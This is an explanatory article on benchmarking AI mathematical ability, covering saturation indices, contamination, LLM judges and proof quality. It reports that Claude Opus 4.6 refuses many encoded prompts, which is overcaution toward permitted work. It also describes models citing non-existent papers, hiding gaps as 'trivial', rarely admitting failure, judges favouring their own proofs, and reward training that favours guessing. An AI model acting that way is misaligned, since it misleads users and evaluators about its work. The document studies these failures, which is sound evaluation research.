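The index is 1 when the five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. They used the square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and without it the largest would have looked unsaturated just because of their size.

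On a 30-question test where the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 90%, the effective size is √30, or about 5.5. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is √((0.0291 + 0.09)/5.5), or about 0.147. The gap of 0.07 is therefore about 0.47 standard errors, and the index is e^(−0.47²), or about 0.80, which counts as high saturation.

Among the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. Older benchmarks were saturated more often (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the last two years), but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. In a statistical model that included all the benchmarks' properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer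 than others of a similar age.

Part of the link between the index and test size comes from the formula, which includes the number of questions. With the same scores, a larger test always gets a lower index. The direction is still right, because larger tests measure small differences better.

Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to whether scores bunched together, and the paper advises benchmark designers not to rely on it. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed even a large benefit. Even if secrecy doesn't prevent bunching, it can make a high score more trustworthy by keeping answers out of training data.

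### How much the index depends on its settings

The choice of α can change the verdict entirely. Here is the same 30-question test with the three values that Akhtar and colleagues tried:

| α | Effective size | Ratio | Index | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.96 | Very high |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.47 | 0.80 | High |
| 1 | 30 | 1.11 | 0.29 | Low |

Real scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 questions from the MATH benchmark, show the same thing. The top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92 at the standard setting. With α = 1, which uses the ordinary standard error, the index would be about 0.14.

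Akhtar and colleagues report that the ranking of benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same when they changed the settings, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92. But only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category when α went from 0.5 to 1, and only 48.3% did when the team compared the top three models instead of the top five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

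The cut-off of 0.7 is also a choice. It corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, much smaller than the 1.96 that researchers normally require before calling a difference real. But the square root makes those standard errors larger than usual, especially for long tests. In ordinary standard errors, this gap is about 1.4 for a 30-question test and 2.8 for a 500-question one. On the longer test, a gap that most statisticians would accept as real can therefore count as saturation.

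Another weakness of the index is that it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, rather than the maximum possible score, so the best models are always near it. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, gets an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. The paper describes this as stagnation, in line with its own definition, but still counts LiveBench among the saturated benchmarks. An 80% threshold has the opposite flaw, because a test would count as saturated even if the top five scores ranged from 81% to 97%. Readers need to know both how high the scores are and how far apart they are.

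### Wrong answer keys

On many tests, a model that answered every question correctly would score below 100%, because some official answers are wrong or some questions are ambiguous. If 2% of the official answers were wrong, it would score 98%. A higher score would mean that the model had matched some of the wrong answers, by luck or because it had been exposed to the answer key.

Faulty questions hardly matter when models score 50%, but they can account for most of the failures when scores approach 100%. Suppose that 20 questions in a set of 1,000 are faulty and a model solves 98% of the sound ones. It fails on about 20 sound questions and on the 20 faulty ones, so faulty questions cause half of its apparent mistakes.

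The MathArena team met this problem when it built Apex, a set of 2025 contest problems that the best models of the time could not solve. Late in the process, further checks of the questions and their official solutions cut the set from 24 questions to 12, because choosing questions that models failed had also brought in faulty ones. Akhtar and colleagues mention a similar case in programming, where OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

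Faults in the test procedure can also lower scores. When the MathArena team raised the limit on code runs in its Project Euler test from 20 per problem to 200, DeepSeek-v3.2's score rose from 25% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash did worse when the prompt included "think step by step", apparently because the phrase made it stop reasoning too early. Each of these effects is many times larger than the gaps between the top models on the AIME.

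### Errors by LLM judges

Proofs have no answer key, so their scores depend on the marker. On the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team compared the marks of three LLM judges with the final marks after human review:

| Author of the proofs | Human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
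| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

As a judge, Gemini gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66.1%, while human graders gave them 47.0%, a difference of eight points on the 42-point paper. All three judges were accurate on GPT-5.4's proofs, which had few faults to miss. Lenient judging therefore raises weaker scores the most and makes a test look more saturated than it is. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 48 percentage points after human review, but it would have led by 29 with Gemini as the only judge.

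The team reduced this bias by combining the judges. A model first rewrote all the proofs in a standard format so that style would influence the marks less. The judges then marked each proof separately and could run code to check calculations. If their marks were close, the lowest one counted. Otherwise, each judge saw the others' assessments and marked again, and the lowest new mark counted. These combined marks agreed closely with the human ones, but this slightly overstates the judges' reliability because the human reviewers could read their explanations. On the two geometry problems, the reviewers also assumed that the judges had collectively found every relevant fault.

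Models do worse on harder tests of judging. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 flawed solutions by planting errors, such as an unjustified step, in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large differences most. Two human experts reached 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and the marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without these aids. On the seven-point scale, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's marks were on average 0.69 points too low, while Kimi K2.5's were 2.24 points too high.

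These results are compatible with MathArena's. Ospanov and colleagues designed their solutions to look right, mostly used single models as judges, and left out Claude Opus 4.6 because it had written some of their other data. The MathArena team revised most of its marking schemes by hand before judging because several first versions were not good enough, but it still found afterwards that small wording problems had often misled the judges. Together, the two studies suggest that LLM marking is fairly reliable with good marking schemes and several strong judges, but that a score from one unchecked judge could be wrong by more than the gap it is supposed to measure.

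Judges may also favour their own work. *The Mathematician's Assistant*, a 2025 paper on AI in mathematical research, describes results from the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of over 5,000 AI-written proofs with human marks. Each model was least accurate when judging its own proofs. The USAMO figures are less clear, and three models are too few to settle the matter. Claude Opus 4.6 gave back between a fifth and a quarter of the marks that human reviewers had deducted, both for its own proofs and for Gemini's.

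When comparing models, bias in a judge is worse than random error. Random mistakes move the scores closer together but leave them in the right order on average. Grading more proofs will then reveal the difference between the models, but it will not correct for a judge that favours one of them.

Human markers also disagree. The two experts in Ospanov and colleagues' study gave the same mark in 58% of cases and came within one point of each other in 85%. Their typical difference was 1.09 points per solution. If such differences were independent, they would add up to about 2.7 of the 42 points on a six-problem paper, or 6%. Markers probably agree more on perfect solutions, but the gap between GPT-5.5 (98.2%) and GPT-5.4 (95.2%) on the 2026 USAMO is only 1.25 points. The MathArena team itself advises against using such short proof contests to rank models.

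### What saturated tests are still good for

A test that no longer separates the best models can still separate smaller ones. *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends the AIME and HMMT for this purpose, and as a shared standard for comparing new training methods. To test a method, a researcher can train one copy of a small model with it and another without it, then give both the same problems. The model has to start well below the maximum score. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes dropping GSM8K from such a comparison because both models already scored near the maximum, so no method could gain more than a point or two.

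Saturated tests also help buyers compare the cost of models that solve nearly every problem. Across MathArena's benchmarks, the estimated average cost per problem is $0.08 for Step 3.5 Flash, $1.44 for GPT-5.4 and $3.16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A test doesn't need thousands of questions to show differences this large.

A test with scores near the maximum can also measure reliability, but this requires more runs. Going from 97% to 99% cuts the failure rate by two thirds. If a task has 30 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the task 40% of the time, and one at 99% completes it 74% of the time. The last few points of a score may therefore matter a great deal in practice, even though they are the hardest to measure.

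An easy test can also reveal a faulty set-up. If a leading model suddenly scores 80% on the AIME, its set-up is probably wrong. But an easy test will not catch every fault. The MathArena team reproduced Claude Opus 4.6's nearly perfect AIME score, but the model did badly on harder contest problems because a missing setting made it keep running out of space to write. The AIME problems were too short to expose this.

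### When saturation means mastery

Saturation is sometimes what a test's designers hoped for. If every pupil in a class gets full marks on the multiplication tables, the test cannot rank them, but the teacher has learned that they know their tables. Akhtar and colleagues likewise argue that if an AI benchmark really measures a skill and the best models all score near the maximum, the most likely explanation is that they have the skill.

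Some evidence can help distinguish mastery from a test that can no longer measure differences in ability. Scores should be near the true ceiling, which rules out cases like LiveBench, and should stay there on new questions. The remaining errors should also come mostly from faulty questions or occasional slips, not from one part of the subject. Results in chemistry don't meet this last condition, because models lose so many of their marks on the arrangement of atoms in space.

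The AIME comes closest to meeting all three. It has new problems every year, the best models now solve nearly all of them, and they would probably do about as well on the next exam. It is reasonable to say they have mastered short-answer mathematics at that level, provided the new problems are not too similar to ones they have already seen.

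## How much of a score comes from having seen similar problems?

In 2025, having seen the problems raised most models' scores on the best-known older contests by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The effect is probably far smaller on new contests, where the best models now also come close to full marks. It is harder to tell how much of those models' scores comes from practice on thousands of older problems that use the same ideas.

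### Copies, variants and practice

A model's training data can prepare it for a test problem by including an exact copy, a close variant, or practice on related problems. For the earlier problem about the largest number that divides n⁵ − n for every n, an exact copy would be a web page that states the problem, perhaps with its answer of 30. A close variant might ask about n⁷ − n, where the same argument gives 42. Practice would be hundreds of other divisibility problems, which teach a solver to factorise an expression and check one prime at a time.

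Only exact copies or close variants of test problems in the training data count as contamination. A test score should show how well a model would do on other problems of the same kind, and training on a copy raises the score without making the model better at those other problems. Practice on past exams also improves performance on future ones, so the score remains a fair estimate of contest ability. Human contestants practice this way too, and their medals still count. But practice can build exam technique as well as reasoning, and a model can work through far more past exams than any student.

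In real training data, variants of test problems are hard to tell apart from ordinary practice problems. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. The team looked for duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They found duplicates for at least 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a website for programming contests. Developers try to filter test problems out of their data, mostly by looking for shared strings of text. The best filter the team tried caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the filters together caught 11%.

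The team then trained three models on data that included rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. The rewritten questions were about as common in this data as the duplicates the team had found in Olmo's training data. The training helped the models answer new questions of the same kind. On the other half of the test, they scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data.

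Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gains mostly did not carry over to related tests. The evidence that they did not carry over is weaker. Olmo 3 scored little better than chance on the test paired with MuSR, so a small improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. In a separate experiment with basic programming problems, training on variants did raise the score on a related test, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

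### Completing a truncated problem

A model that can recite most of a test has almost certainly seen it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without receiving the full question. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, reproduced 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. Qwen completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025, which took place after its release.

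The result depends on how much of the problem the model receives. Given 80% of the text, Qwen filled in the rest of five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and Llama three, probably because the end of a question is often easy to guess. The test therefore needs an unseen contest for comparison. It also misses some contamination, because a model may remember a solution without the problem's exact wording.

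Contamination had also misled researchers studying training methods. Other teams had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose even when they rewarded its answers at random during training. Wu and colleagues reproduced this result, then repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on the new problems, so the random rewards had probably just helped the model retrieve memorised answers. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models, but they show how badly contamination can distort a popular benchmark.

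### Contests held after a model's release

Comparing old contests with new ones can reveal contamination even if a model cannot recite the problems. But one year's paper may be harder than another's, so Balunovic and colleagues used human results to adjust for difficulty, assuming that a given rank among the contestants reflects about the same ability each year. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 results implied. QwQ-Preview-32B, another Alibaba model, scored nearly 60 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, which is less famous and therefore less likely to be in training data.

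An unadjusted comparison of scores on older and newer problems can mislead. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a model with training data up to July 2024 solved 58.5% of the AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, but only 36.7% of those from 2025. The gap came from problems on which the model never finished its reasoning, though it could be mistaken for contamination. The model finished 62.0% of the older problems and 11 of the 30 new ones, and it got all 11 right.

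When the model did not finish, it still gave the right answer to 6.6% of the older problems and to none of the 19 new ones. The paper takes this as a sign of partly memorised answers. The evidence is thin, because a model with a 6.6% success rate would still get none of 19 right about 27% of the time.

New contests rule out most exact copies of problems, but not close variants. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one of the 30 HMMT problems. These were mostly easier problems and did not change the overall results. An obscure contest is not a reliable safeguard either. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (Golladay and Bani Yaghoub, 2025) used a little-known Missouri contest to reduce contamination, but that contest takes some of its problems from the Putnam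 and the Soviet olympiads.

An exam's release date also doesn't prove that its problems were new to a model unless the model's training data is known to end before that date. Zhao and colleagues did not know when each model's training data ended, so they present their 2026 scores as a measure of what models can do on public exams, not as proof that the problems were new to the models.

They make one narrow exception, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out before the 2025 exams and scored just above the gold thresholds. Its chemistry margin of 0.11 points is too small to matter. When the team repeated the 2026 chemistry exam with three other models, even the most consistent model's total varied by 1.5 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily have missed gold on another run. It would still have earned about 60% of the marks on an exam it had probably never seen. GPT-5 came out after both exams but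 scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 2.3 points in physics and 4.9 in chemistry, so a later release date does not guarantee an advantage.

### Changing the numbers or the wording

Another approach is to alter a problem so that a memorised answer is wrong. *SciDA* (2025) took about 1,000 olympiad-level problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, replaced their numbers with random ones and used a program to calculate the new answers. OpenAI's o3 scored 52.2% with the original numbers and 36.9% with random ones, and most of the 14 models tested lost between 10 and 20 points.

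Memorisation is only one possible reason that scores fall when a problem's numbers are replaced with random values. Contest problems often have numbers that cancel neatly, so random values can also make an easy calculation awkward. *SciDA* reports the largest relative losses in mathematics and physics, and suggests that models had memorised the classic number patterns in those subjects. This fits GPT-4o, whose mathematics score fell from 24.8% to 6.8%. But o3 lost the most in biology, falling from 82.3% to 49.7%.

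Changing only the variable names in a problem does not make the arithmetic harder. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 Putnam problems and includes programs that generate new versions of 100 of them. The programs change the variable names and wording in 63 of these problems, and also change constants in the other 37. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the original problems and scored 19.6 percentage points lower on the new versions.

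If the new names and wording had not lowered the model's score, it would have had to fail about 20 of the 37 problems with new constants after solving the originals. At its usual success rate, it would have solved only about 16 of those originals. The new names and wording alone therefore probably lowered its score, which is hard to explain without some memory of the originals.

Later results are more mixed. In the Google DeepMind paper *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) altered 400 olympiad problems by changing names and numbers, adding irrelevant details or rewriting equations in an equivalent form. The three models they compared on both versions scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower on the altered problems.

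The same team found much larger gaps when models had to write proofs. It compared scores on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, which had been public for months, with scores on 18 problems that IMO medalists had written for the benchmark. xAI's Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the USAMO and 11.1% on the new problems, and o3 scored 52.4% and 15.1%. Google's own IMO system scored 69.0% and 61.1%.

The new problems may have been harder, but Google's system scored only eight points lower on them, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of Grok's drop. This comparison needs some caution, because Luong and colleagues used the benchmark while developing Google's system. Three of Grok's 18 answers also failed to arrive and counted as zero, but excluding them would raise its score only to about 13%.

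In the closest repeat with 2026 models, *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 without changing the numbers. It rewrote the problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or alternating the letters of two problems, and gave the models instructions for decoding each one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept their scores, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. For the open-weight models, which anyone can download, accuracy fell by up to 54% on average.

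The leading models therefore do not depend on a problem looking familiar. However, the test cannot rule out memory, because a model that decodes the text recovers the original problem and may recall its answer. A lower score is not evidence of memory either, since the model may decode the text incorrectly or use up its reasoning space on decoding.

### Changing the method

A solver who has memorised a method can still use it when the numbers change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo et al., 2025) tested what happens when the method stops working. Twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and wrote two new versions of each. The original method still worked on one version, but a small change to the text made it fail on the other. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the versions with the same method and 78.5% on those that needed a different one.

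One of the original problems is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the new version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must be sitting next to both the first and the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the new version right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the problem as if it were the original and answered 1/12.

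The problems that needed a new method were also harder, so habit cannot explain the whole drop. The team inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to memory, for example when the model used a familiar method without checking that it still applied. If that share is typical, habit would explain about six of the 16 points that o1-mini lost. All the models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the best current models make far fewer mistakes at this level.

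### New problems, old ideas

Copying cannot explain most of the best models' current scores. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, and Claude Opus 5 produced a full set of proofs for the 2026 IMO. Both sets of problems were almost certainly too recent to be in the models' training data. Even if these scores were inflated by 20 points, as some scores on AIME 2024 were, they would still be far above the 5% that most models failed to reach on the 2025 USAMO.

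Sceptics can reply that a new problem does not have to contain a new idea. A model that has practised all the standard techniques might solve almost any contest problem by finding which technique applies.

*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a fairly small model that earned full marks on 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USAMO, using repeated search and self-correction. Its main strength was translating problems into standard frameworks. In geometry, it used coordinates or complex numbers, where human contestants would more often look for a helpful extra line or circle. In number theory, it sorted numbers by their remainders. One of its two failures was the last problem of the 2025 IMO, which Google's and OpenAI's systems also failed to solve.

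Both sides can cite this result. Finding a framework that fits a new problem and applying it without mistakes is a large part of mathematical reasoning, and human medalists also rely on techniques they have practised. But if most contest problems can be solved with a standard framework, a high score is weak evidence of how a model would handle a problem that can't.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this by controlling which problems they trained a model on. They wrote 40 programs, each generating one type of problem, and used 1,000 training problems for each kind of experiment. The main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose relative of the model that had memorised MATH-500.

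Training on easy problems raised models' scores on harder problems of the same type by 53 points for one kind of logic puzzle, but by only eight points in geometry. Practising two skills separately helped much less with problems that combined them. For example, a model might practise finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, then be asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Models usually improved at both skills but not at the combination.

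Training on related problems barely helped the model when a test problem needed a new strategy. One type of training problem asks for the roots of a cubic polynomial, which a solver can find by testing a list of possible fractions. The corresponding test problem is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0, which has no fraction as a solution. It can be solved by substituting x = t − 2/t, which gives t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, a quadratic equation in t⁵ that leads to x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4. In most experiments of this kind, the model's score stayed near zero after training. In one, on matrix rank, the model did fairly well before training and worse afterward.

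These results show that practising one method does not teach a small model to invent another. Today's leading models might still succeed, because they are much stronger and have trained on far more mathematics. They may well have seen this substitution before, as a well-prepared contestant might have, in which case it would not be a new idea to them.

Results from stronger models are harder to interpret. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) has 25 problems that go well beyond contest mathematics. In April 2026, every leading model it tested scored below 10%, even with web search and programming tools, although the same models or closely related ones scored almost 100% on the AIME. Stronger models have come out since. The problems also require specialist knowledge and very long arguments, so a low score does not show that a model failed because it needed a new idea. Repeating *OMEGA*'s experiments with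 a leading model would be more informative, but researchers would need to know what the model had been trained on, and the companies that build these models do not publish their training data.

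## Can a model score well without sound reasoning?

In 2025, models often reached correct final answers through arguments that did not support them. By 2026, the best models could write complete proofs for nearly every problem on a national or international olympiad, so unsound reasoning is now a much weaker objection to their contest scores. The objection still applies to many other models and to some kinds of problem, most clearly when a model is asked to prove a false statement, which contests don't do.

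### Clues in the exam format

Solvers can infer things about a contest problem that it doesn't state. They know it has an answer, because a committee has checked. They often know the answer's form too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a problem that begins "determine all positive integers k" must have an answer short enough to write down. A statement that follows "prove that" is true. The data are sufficient and usually all necessary, so a physics student who hasn't yet used the temperature of the gas has good reason to recheck their approach. Solvers also know that a well-prepared teenager can find and write out a solution in an hour or two.

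Olympiad problems are set to be solvable, usually with a neat answer, and knowing this narrows the search. A solver who arrives at an ugly expression suspects a mistake, and one who finds a formula that fits five small cases can trust it more than a researcher could. A researcher has no such assurances, because the conjecture may be false, the crucial measurement may be missing, or the shortest proof may run to hundreds of pages.

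Human contestants use the same clues, and using them well is part of exam technique. These clues inflate scores mainly under final-answer grading, which does not check the argument.

### A right answer without a proof

The fifth problem of the 2025 USAMO asks for every positive integer k such that

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive integer n. Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i objects from n, so for n = 2 the three values are 1, 2 and 1.

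A solver might start with small cases. For n = 1, the expression is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, whatever k is. For n = 2, it is (2 + 2^k)/3. Dividing 2^k by 3 leaves a remainder of 2 if k is odd and 1 if k is even, so 2 + 2^k is a multiple of 3 only when k is even. This rules out every odd k. The solver then tries some even values. With k = 2, the expression is 20/4 = 5 for n = 3 and 70/5 = 14 for n = 4. With k = 4, it is 164/4 = 41 and 1,810/5 = 362 for the same n. The solver answers "all even k", which is correct.

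This solution would get full marks under final-answer grading, although it proves only the easy half. It doesn't show that k = 4 still works when n = 50, and most of the problem's difficulty is in proving that every even k always works. A pattern that holds in small cases can fail in larger ones. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

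Petrov and colleagues had judges mark full solutions to this problem in 2025, and none of the eleven models averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. Alibaba's QwQ correctly concluded that the answer was all even numbers, but then reasoned that the problem needed a single boxed answer and wrote 2. DeepSeek-R1 tested k = 4 but miscalculated the sum at n = 7 as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016. Its sum, unlike the correct one, is not divisible by 8, so the model rejected a value of k that works.

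### What human markers found in 2025

Three studies from 2025 compared models' final answers with the arguments behind them. The models are now well out of date, but the results show why researchers stopped trusting final answers alone.

*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri et al., 2025) tested five models using 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023. These problems need only school mathematics, and the selection committee looks for original ideas. Seven evaluators marked the models' solutions as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Each evaluator was a former national olympiad medalist or had, or was working towards, a relevant PhD. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, produced fully correct solutions to 3.8% of the problems.

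Some of the problems had a definite final answer, and the models did much better when judged by those answers alone. DeepSeek-R1 got 63.2% of the answers right, but none of the solutions behind them was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of correct answers backed by a fully correct solution, at 14.3%. The results table gives no counts, but figures such as 14.3% (one in seven) and 12.5% (one in eight) suggest that the number of answers was small, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap. Contamination does not explain the failures, because the shortlists had been public for years and exposure to them should have helped.

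In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a smaller gap on a wider range of problems. They collected DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ solutions to 146 problems with a final answer, and graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning in three rounds of review.

| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
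| Preliminary round, China Mathematical Olympiad | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| IMO | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| Online collection of high-school olympiad problems | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 49.6% |

Some of the other half were more than guesses. Guo and colleagues counted reasoning as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, so a long and otherwise good solution failed if it contained one unjustified claim. An olympiad examiner might have given such a solution five or six points out of seven. Still, none of the 13 correct answers to IMO problems came with a sound argument, which agrees with the shortlist study.

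The errors also differed by type of problem. Mahdavi and colleagues found that when a problem had a final answer, models more often generalised from a few examples or tried values until one worked. One such problem is to find all functions f with f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model can check that f(x) = kx works and stop without considering whether any other function does. When a problem had no final answer, models more often invented false facts or proposed a method without showing that it worked.

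The failures that Petrov and colleagues recorded on the 2025 USAMO were similar, even though their prompt told the models that human judges would mark the proofs and that stating the result was not enough. The judges sorted the first serious error in each solution into one of four groups:

- flawed logic, such as a step that does not follow
- an unproven or false assumption
- a strategy that could not work
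- a mistake in algebra or arithmetic

Flawed logic was the most common error. For example, Google's Flash-Thinking model had to prove something about every polynomial of a certain kind, but it checked only one convenient polynomial and treated that as a general proof. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped a crucial step, calling it "trivial". Gemini 2.5 Pro cited papers that do not appear to exist, including in all four of its attempts at the last problem. The models were mostly good at calculation. Nine of the 44 attempts at the geometry problem were correct, and all nine used long algebra instead of a geometric idea, which is inelegant but sound.

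Clues from the format did not always help. In one problem, the task was to determine whether Alice or Bob could force a win in a game, so a random guess had a 50% chance of being right. Most models produced arguments for Bob, but the correct answer is Alice.

Most worryingly, the models almost never admitted failure. Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. Across all the attempts by the eleven models, Petrov and colleagues noted only two in which a model, o3 both times, conceded that it had no rigorous solution. The models may not have been able to tell whether their solutions were correct. When Mahdavi and colleagues showed five models a correct and an incorrect solution and asked which was correct, the models chose correctly between 46% and 57% of the time, close to chance.

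### How training could reward guessing

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a program rewards successful attempts. For mathematics, the easiest test of success is whether the final answer matches the answer key. The program looks for the answer in a marked box, which explains why QwQ tends to box a number even when the problem does not require one.

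GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, has the model write a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that, of eight solutions, three reach the right answer with a real proof and two guess it from small cases. One argues carefully but gets the wrong answer because of a slip in the last line, and the other two are simply wrong. The five right answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average is 0.625. Before rescaling, each right answer gets a score of 1 − 0.625 = +0.375, and each wrong one gets −0.625. Training then makes the model more likely to write text like the solutions with positive scores and less likely to write text like the rest.

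Training encourages the two guesses exactly as much as the three proofs, and discourages the careful argument with the slip as much as the nonsense. If guessing finds the answer more often than a full argument does, training will favour guessing. The effect should be weaker when answers are hard to guess, because a model then rarely earns the reward without working through most of the problem.

Flawed solutions can also spread from one model to the next, because developers train new models on solutions written by older ones. Guo and colleagues report that 57.7% of the solutions they sampled from one such training set contained flawed reasoning. However, their results table gives 57.7% as the share of correct answers with sound reasoning for problems from that set, so one of the two statements may be wrong.

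None of the three studies tested the explanation directly, and Mahdavi and colleagues offer it as a conjecture. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for valid arguments. Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation, which is that proving a result is harder than finding it, for people as well as models. A system of middling ability will therefore produce more correct answers than correct proofs, however its developers trained it.

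### The reply from 2026

The best models now do well in proof contests, where a bare answer earns almost nothing, so they can no longer be mainly guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO after human review, and human experts gave full marks to Claude Opus 5's proofs for that year's IMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the human judges of the USAMO proofs consistently found GPT-5.4's the easiest to follow, with clear structure and well-chosen intermediate results. Proofs by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 were often too short and left out important details.

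Each model's final-answer score can be compared with its proof score. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on MathArena's final-answer contests, which include problems chosen for being very hard, so its proof score is higher than its answer score. DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 76.1% on answers and 60.7% on USAMO proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% and 47.0%. The problems differ, so the gaps are only a rough guide, but even the widest is much narrower than the gaps of early 2025, when models that did very well on the AIME scored below 5% on the USAMO. The strongest models have largely closed the gap on contest problems, but a high final-answer score from any other model is still weak evidence that it can justify its answers.

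University mathematics shows a similar pattern. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts marked proofs by five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. The models did almost perfectly on problems with a standard method, such as evaluating an integral with the residue theorem. In analysis, the rigorous theory behind calculus, they often averaged about 0.88 out of 1, but far fewer proofs reached the pass mark of 0.9. Many of these proofs looked rigorous but failed on one precise logical step.

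### Which failures remain

Contest proofs still go wrong most often in combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements and finite structures. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 olympiad problems in this field from contests held between 2000 and 2025. Ten models wrote four solutions to each problem, and an LLM judge gave every proof 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Half of the problems also required the model to construct a specific object, such as a colouring or a tiling, in a format that a program could check.

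The last problem of the 2025 IMO shows why building the object is a useful test. The task is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. A full solution must prove that fewer than 2,112 tiles cannot work and give an arrangement of 2,112 that does. When the grid's side n is a perfect square, the answer is n + 2√n − 3. *ComBench* uses a 25 × 25 grid for the arrangement, where the formula gives 32 tiles. A vague description of a tiling can sound convincing, but a program can check whether every row and column has exactly one gap.

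GPT-5.5 did best, averaging 65.4%, or 75.3% counting only its best of four attempts at each problem. On the problems that required an object, its proofs earned 72.3%, and 75.0% of its objects passed the check. Zhang and colleagues lower a high proof mark if the object fails, which reduced GPT-5.5's proof score to 68.4%. Some failed objects may reflect a good idea in the wrong format, but the drop shows that the judge had given high marks to some arguments for objects that the model could not produce.

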